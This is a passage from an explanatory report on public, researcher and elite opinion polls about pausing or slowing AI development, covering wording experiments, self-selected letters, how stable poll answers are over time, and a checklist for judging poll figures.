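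Researchers also gave inconsistent answers about extinction. Each respondent got one of three questions. When asked for the chance that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, 1,321 people gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. Another 661 people, asked about the same outcome resulting from a human inability to control AI, gave an average of 19.4% and a median of 10%. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second figure should be no higher than the first. The 3.2-point gap between the averages has a margin of error of about 2.3 points, so it is probably not due to chance. Because the researchers were estimating likelihood, this is a clearer example of the conjunction fallacy than YouGov's result on the public's concern about extinction.

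Grace and colleagues added work on AI bias to the examples of safety research in one version of a question, but this made no detectable difference to how much priority researchers thought the field should get. With 1,329 respondents, the survey would probably have detected any effect that wasn't small. In May 2024, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* compared asking how likely AI with subjective experience was by given dates with asking when its likelihood would reach given levels. It found no significant difference in when respondents thought the chance would reach 50%. There was more sign of a gap at higher probabilities. The median AI researcher gave a 70% chance of such systems existing by 2100, while the median researcher asked when the chance would reach 90% also answered 2100. The second group couldn't answer "never", which may have made their dates earlier.

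The question on safety research suggests that researchers' opinions on what should be done may be steadier than their forecasts. But one small change to a list of examples is a weak test, and Grace and colleagues report only one version of the question on preferred speed. A survey of the same size could test this properly by asking half of its 2,778 researchers about a "pause" and half about a "ban". It would have a good chance of detecting a difference of just over five percentage points.

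### An AI project with and without safeguards

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* also included an experiment about a decision rather than a forecast, which used the same wording for AI researchers and the US public. Respondents imagined working at a technology company ten years in the future and coming to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience. A random third read nothing more, another third read that the company had no safeguards or norms to reduce the likelihood that the model would have negative or painful experiences, and the rest read that it did have safeguards. Respondents then said how far they supported or opposed the project.

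| Respondents | What they read about safeguards | Support | Oppose | Neither or don't know | Average (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Nothing | 54% | 20% | 26% | 0.52 |
| AI researchers | None in place | 22% | 56% | 22% | −0.60 |
| AI researchers | In place | 56% | 18% | 26% | 0.54 |
| US public | Nothing | 42% | 34% | 24% | 0.04 |
| US public | None in place | 21% | 60% | 19% | −0.70 |
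| US public | In place | 48% | 30% | 22% | 0.25 |

Learning that there were no safeguards cut support by 32 points among researchers and 21 points among the public, so expertise evidently didn't make people less responsive. Researchers' average score fell by 1.12 points and the public's by 0.74, a difference only just larger than chance would usually produce.

Telling people that safeguards were in place made no significant difference compared with telling them nothing. Perhaps most respondents had already assumed that a company in this position would have some. Or the mention of painful experiences may have worried people about as much as the safeguards reassured them. If the first explanation is right, respondents in ordinary AI polls who hear nothing about safeguards may be picturing a more careful industry than the one that exists.

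The experiment asked respondents about a single project, not a general pause, and the safeguards protected the AI from suffering rather than people from the AI. The drop in support is not strictly a framing effect, because a project without safeguards is a different project from one with them. The result is still relevant to the view that people want safeguards more than a halt, since many respondents in both groups supported or opposed the same technology depending on how the company managed it.

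The two groups also reacted similarly to the strength of a proposal. On the same scale, researchers averaged −0.91 for a government ban on AI with subjective experience, −0.70 for developers never building it, −0.53 for governments discouraging it, −0.38 for developers actively trying to avoid it and 0.79 for developers implementing safeguards now. The public ranked the five proposals in the same order but was 0.64 to 0.90 points more favourable to each. Both groups read the same words, so the wording can't explain the gap between them. The researchers who chose to take part were less willing than the public to restrict this kind of AI.

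### Signed letters and speeches by company leaders

Company leaders have mostly stated their views in speeches and signed statements. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* reported in July that more than 1,000 staff of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed a public letter about slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI also supported pacing the advance of AI's capabilities. Ortutay and Sanders reported that company leaders continued to call for a slowdown into the autumn.

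These statements are good evidence of what the people who made them were willing to endorse in public. They can't show what share of company leaders or staff agree, because signers select themselves. A survey can record how many of the people it contacted didn't answer, but a letter has no such list, so 1,000 signatures could represent most of the people who read it or a small minority. Missing signatures are also hard to interpret. Yudkowsky didn't sign the 2023 letter because he thought it asked for too little, but a count of signatures would group him with people who thought it asked for too much.

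Self-selection can make a large difference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put an adapted version of Grace and colleagues' extinction question to people attending a talk on the subject at Harvard, who are unlikely to be representative of Harvard, let alone of AI researchers. Before the talk, their average estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. Self-selection doesn't account for the whole gap, because the audience also answered a slightly different question, chose from broad bands and had more than two further years of AI progress to consider.

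Signers also agree to wording that someone else chose, usually to attract as many names as possible. The July 2026 letter argued that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. The CBS News headline described this as a demand for a slowdown. Someone could sign the letter because they wanted to slow AI immediately, or because they wanted governments to be able to slow it later if something went wrong. The October 2025 statement, whose signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton (SiliconANGLE, 2025), was much firmer and called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Adding up the names on the two documents would combine people who want a ban with people who want only the option to slow AI later.

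Leaders may also have other reasons for what they say. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that critics of the 2023 letters accused prominent signatories of trying to shut out competitors, and pointed out that some ran AI companies and could have paused their own work. The second criticism is less damaging than it sounds, because a leader can sincerely want everyone to slow down without wanting to do so alone. The doubts that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind expressed about an agreement fit that position. A useful survey of company leaders would therefore ask separately whether they would slow down if their rivals did and whether they would if their rivals didn't. Grace and colleagues avoided this problem by telling researchers to assume that all projects would change speed together.

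A representative sample matters less when polling company leaders than when polling the public. Only a handful of companies can train the most advanced models, so what each of their chief executives is prepared to do matters more than the average opinion among executives.

### Officials and foreign policy experts

Officials' speeches have the same limits as company leaders' speeches. President Trump's opposition to a slowdown is weak evidence of what legislators or civil servants think in private.

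Surveys of people close to government don't always ask about slowing AI. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* summarises a 2026 survey of foreign policy experts by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. Only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI by 2035, and more than 70% thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change. Respondents saw an agreement between the United States and China as the most likely route to binding rules. These are predictions, and someone who expects governments to fall behind could conclude either that AI should slow down or that trying to slow it would be futile. The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, which includes policy researchers and industry leaders as well as AI scientists, also mainly produces forecasts. The spring 2026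 questions in its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* cover how fast members expect AI to progress and how they expect it to affect people's lives.

A wording experiment on legislators would have too few participants to detect small effects. The US Congress has 535 members. If 15% replied, as in the survey of AI researchers, a pollster would have about 80 people, or 40 per arm, and would have a good chance of detecting a difference only if it were about 31 points or more. The experiment could detect an effect as large as the 42-point drop in support for a ban in the AI Policy Institute's survey, but it would almost certainly miss one as small as the four-point gap in YouGov's experiment. A pollster could test smaller changes of wording on congressional staff, who are more numerous, but staff might answer differently from the members they work for.

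## How far poll answers reflect settled opinion

Even a carefully worded poll records only one answer from each person on one day. If 60% of people support a pause in both January and June, the totals can't show whether the supporters are the same people or whether, for example, a fifth of the population changed sides, half in each direction.

### How people arrive at an answer

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many people have no real opinion even on issues that politicians have fought over for years. He thought they politely pick an answer almost at random when an interviewer asks, and that these non-attitudes explain why so many people answer differently when a pollster asks again.

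George Bishop, another political scientist, tested for non-attitudes by asking Americans whether to repeal the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", a law his team had invented. University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair* (2019) reports that a third gave a firm opinion. HuffPost's *Beware* reports that in one experiment, the share giving an opinion fell from 24% to 4% when Bishop's team let people answer that they hadn't thought much about the issue.

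HuffPost and YouGov repeated the question online in 2013 with "unsure" as one of the answers, and 15% gave an opinion. When they told other respondents that President Obama wanted to repeal the act, 39% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats disagreed. When the question named Republicans in Congress instead, 28% of Democrats and 4% of Republicans disagreed. These respondents knew nothing about the act, so they relied on the politician or party named in the question.

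In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), Zaller and Feldman proposed that most people have reasons to take either side of an issue and answer from the reasons that come to mind. Recent news or an earlier question can change which ones do. In a Cold War experiment they cite, 37% of Americans said the United States should admit communist reporters. Among those who were first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters, 73% said so. On this theory, someone who changes their answer may know the issue well but have thought of a different reason.

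Zaller and Feldman examined interviews with the same Americans in January and June 1980. On typical questions, only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times. But most of the others moved to or from a middle position or "unsure". On relations with Russia, 13% switched sides, as did 10% on government services.

More recent work suggests that some inconsistency is normal even among people with clear preferences. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked people the same two-option question twice in one survey, with other questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% changed their answer. Improving the wording made little difference. In another test, Jenke and King told people that one candidate had a three-in-four chance of being better for them and the country, then had them vote for four offices on that basis. Choosing that candidate every time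 was the best strategy, but 45% split their votes.

If a person gives their usual answer with probability p, and the two answers are independent, then:

**chance of changing the answer = 2p(1 − p)**

The 23% could therefore come from a population in which everyone gives their usual answer 87% of the time, or from one in which 46% of people flip a coin and the rest always give the same answer. A pollster could tell the two apart by asking four times, because 17% of people in the second population would give each answer twice, compared with 8% in the first.

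Random answers can't create a majority for a pause, because they pull the result towards 50%. In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll, 67% of those who took a side supported a pause. If 46% of them had answered at random, support among the rest would have been 81%. People without an opinion could inflate support only if they leaned towards a pause, perhaps because "pause" sounds like the safe answer.

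### What the theories predict for AI

These accounts lead to different expectations about polls on slowing AI:

| If most answers come from | "Not sure", when offered | Changes of wording | The same person asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | Very common | Answers follow any cue in the question | Often a different answer |
| A mix of reasons | Fairly common | Matter if they bring different reasons to mind | Often a different answer, though seldom the opposite one |
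| A settled view | Uncommon | Matter little unless the policy changes | Usually the same answer |

The "not sure" rates suggest that most people have some view of a pause. In the 2013 poll, 85% were unsure about the invented act. Ten years later, YouGov asked about a six-month pause without giving any arguments, and 57% supported it, 22% opposed it and 21% took no side. If people with no view of a pause had made up answers at the same rate as people asked about the act, only about 4% of all respondents would have done so.

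That estimate is probably too low, since "pause" and "AI" are easier to react to than the name of an unknown law. Suppose instead that half of the people with no view answered anyway, and that all of them chose support. Genuine supporters would then be 36% of the sample, which is still more than the 22% who opposed a pause but no longer a majority.

Concern about AI is common both among people who feel they know a lot about it and among those who feel they know little. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 79% of adults who felt they knew a great deal about AI were very or somewhat concerned, compared with 70% of those who felt they knew hardly anything. In the first group 50% were very concerned, compared with 31% in the second. People rated their own knowledge, so some who said they knew a great deal may have overestimated how much they knew.

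The evidence on wording is mixed. YouGov's experiment found no clear effect from adding arguments, and support for a ban could have depended so heavily on the alternative because people rank the options in a fixed order. Opinion on data centres also looks firm after allowing for differences in the answer options. Quinnipiac found that 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community and 24% supported one. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found that 49% opposed new data centres in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. Among people who took a side, opposition was 73% in the Quinnipiac poll and 70% in the Annenberg poll, even though one used telephone interviews and the other was mostly online.

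Answers to broader questions are less steady. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* reports that 18% of Americans were optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society, while 44% were optimistic about its future development. Pessimism hardly differed, at 39% and 41%. The firm doesn't present this as a randomised comparison, and 29% were unsure on the first question, compared with at most 15% on the second. Still, the pattern suggests that many optimists, unlike most pessimists, hold their view weakly enough to switch to a vaguer answer.

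### Changes over time

*Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) presents the longest series of frequent polls on the subject. Since April 2024, an automated system has recruited 11 new American respondents a day through Prolific and asked how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". On a scale from −3 to 3, average support fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days to 0.46 in the last 30 days before June 2026. With about 330 people in each period, the margin of error on that drop is roughly 0.25, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

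Jones estimates that support rose until about April 2025 and then declined more than twice as fast as it had risen. Two pollsters with different methods found a similar turn. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share expecting AI to do more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. In Quinnipiac's telephone polls, that share rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, while the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. If most people were answering at random, their changes would cancel out instead of producing a similar turn in all three series.

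Gallup's overall share was also almost the same in 2026 as in 2023, but opinion moved in opposite directions by age. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 30% to 47%. They are about a fifth of the adult population, so the share among older adults must have fallen by five or six points.

Jones's respondents could explain their answers, and their explanations give some support to Zaller and Feldman's theory. The odds that an explanation mentioned water or electricity rose more than sixfold each year, so the reasons people had in mind were changing as support fell. Many people also had reasons on both sides. One freelance artist who had lost work to AI still somewhat agreed with developing it further because it might lead to amazing things, but wanted to "proceed with caution".

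Jones concludes that rapid progress in AI has not yet made Americans want a pause. The question can't establish that, because the artist's answer counts as support for development, yet someone with the same views could easily support a temporary pause or think AI is moving too fast. The series is better evidence about the direction of opinion than about support for any policy.

None of these series shows whether individuals answer consistently over time. Jones recruits new people every day, and according to *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, the AIMS survey excluded anyone who had taken part in an earlier wave. The AIMS result on a six-month pause matched YouGov's, but the two surveys polled different people.

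Some researchers survey the same people repeatedly. The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien, a German research centre, designed a series of six surveys on how people's use and views of systems such as ChatGPT develop. *A four-wave longitudinal study on attitudes toward the use of AI* (Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues, 2025) examined attitudes to AI in 12 areas, including medicine and education. Both projects concern the use of AI. No published panel appears to have asked the same people twice about pausing its development, which would be the most direct test of whether opinion on a pause is settled.

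### Competing messages and long campaigns

Experiments that present only one side of an argument tend to overstate how much it would change opinion outside a survey. The political scientists Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault found in 2004 that people who read opposing frames together tended to rely on their own values instead of the framing. When Dennis Chong and James Druckman later presented opposing messages at different times, most people gave more weight to the latest message because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who had thought carefully about the first message were more likely to stick with it.

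Blue Rose Research compared more than 1,000 political videos in experiments within surveys and found that populist messages about AI increased support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did. But voters in a real campaign might not watch the video, might see a reply the next day and might not vote for another month. The eight-week chatbot experiment suggests that effects in surveys and in real campaigns could differ by a factor of about ten.

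The effect of an argument also depends on who makes it, which a poll question can leave out but a campaign can't. Blue Rose Research found that 36% of Americans trusted leaders in government and the technology industry when they claimed AI would create productivity that benefits everyone, while 56% did not. A warning about the downsides of a pause could therefore be less persuasive coming from companies than it is in a poll question that names no source.

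A small framing effect in a survey doesn't mean opinion would hold up through a long campaign. YouGov's poll gave critics of the 2023 letter one sentence. An organised opposition could spend months linking a pause to lost jobs or delayed medicines, and supporters could use each new accident to argue for one. Repeated messages can keep an effect from fading, and events can give people reasons that nobody had at the time of the poll.

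Party leaders could have an even larger influence. People used party cues to judge a law that didn't exist, and many Americans don't yet have such a cue on AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better or worse than Donald Trump. On AI regulation, 24% expected no difference, the highest share for any issue. The share who thought Harris would have handled AI regulation better was 65 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, compared with gaps of 75 points or more on immigration, inflation and the economy.

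Since December 2024, the month after Trump won the presidency, Republicans in Jones's series have supported AI development more than Democrats have. If Republican leaders campaigned against a pause, the results on the invented act suggest that some Republicans would turn against it and some Democrats would support it more. A pause might keep its overall majority but would probably lose bipartisan support.

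### Whether people vote on it

An issue's salience, or how much it matters to people compared with other issues, is separate from how settled their views on it are. A voter can be certain that AI development should slow down and still choose a candidate because of grocery prices.

AI's salience was low but rising at the start of 2026. Blue Rose Research ranked it 29th of 39 issues, although it had gained more importance over the previous year than any other. It was still at the bottom of the list in the Bores poll that September. In The Argument's poll, 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. If a third of those voters changed candidates because of AI, 2% of all votes would move. That could decide a close race, but only if most of them moved in the same direction.

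Wins for candidates backed by AI safety campaigners would be weak evidence of demand for a pause. Campaign groups can improve their record by backing likely winners, and a candidate who favours safety rules may oppose a pause. But consistent wins would count against the idea that supporting AI safety loses candidates many votes. Legislators may also act on an issue that few people vote on, particularly if they expect it to matter more at the next election.

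Opinion on AI may first affect how people vote in local disputes, because people can see what they stand to lose. In Quinnipiac's poll, 72% of those who opposed a data centre in their community gave electricity costs as a reason, and 64% gave water use. A worldwide pause on training has no such visible effect on a household, so it is harder to predict how people would vote on one.

### Who is missing from the evidence

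Most of these polls cover only the United States, and many rely on opt-in panels. In Jones's opt-in sample, only 5% of respondents were 65 or older, although that group makes up more than a fifth of American adults. Such panels can still show a trend if their bias stays the same, and Gallup and Quinnipiac support the trend by finding the same turn in opinion. The level of support for a pause is less certain because the best-known questions on it all went to opt-in samples.

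Some people in Britain also gave opinions on Bishop's invented act when YouGov asked about it. *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*, by Jonathan Jones in the Spectator, reports that 9% wanted to repeal it and 9% didn't. That total of 18% is close to the 15% who gave an opinion in the American poll. *Fictitious Issues Revisited* (2010) had already found that a significant minority of the British public would evaluate policies that did not exist.

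European evidence on attitudes to AI again shows that answers depend heavily on what people picture. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) found that the Swiss had become less accepting of AI, whereas a British survey found that people saw more benefits than concerns. The Swiss researchers point out that they asked about AI in high-impact decisions, while the British survey included uses such as virtual assistants and took place before the generative AI boom. The contrast may therefore have little to do with nationality.

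Researchers have run randomised experiments on AI messages in Britain, Germany and Italy, but no British, European or Asian experiment appears to have varied the wording of a question about a pause. American results may not apply in other countries. A warning about losing the lead to China means something different in a country that isn't ahead in AI. Lundgren and Tallberg also found, in a seven-country experiment, that the preference for safety over innovation was weaker in India and China than in the other countries.

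### What to check before trusting a figure on pausing AI

- **The policy:** which systems would pause, for how long, in which countries and on whose orders.
- **The full question:** any arguments or costs it mentioned, and the questions that came before it.
- **The answers:** what respondents could choose instead of a pause, and whether they could be neutral or unsure. If two polls differ on this, compare support among people who took a side.
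- **The sample:** whether people volunteered for the panel or the pollster selected them at random, and whether the figure covers all adults, voters or one party.
- **The comparison:** whether a claimed effect of wording comes from random assignment or from two separate polls, and whether the gap exceeds the margin of error on a difference.
- **The trend:** whether the wording stayed the same, and whether the pollster went back to the same people.
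- **The sponsor:** who paid, and whether they published every question and result.
- **The priority:** how important respondents thought the issue was, if anyone asked them.
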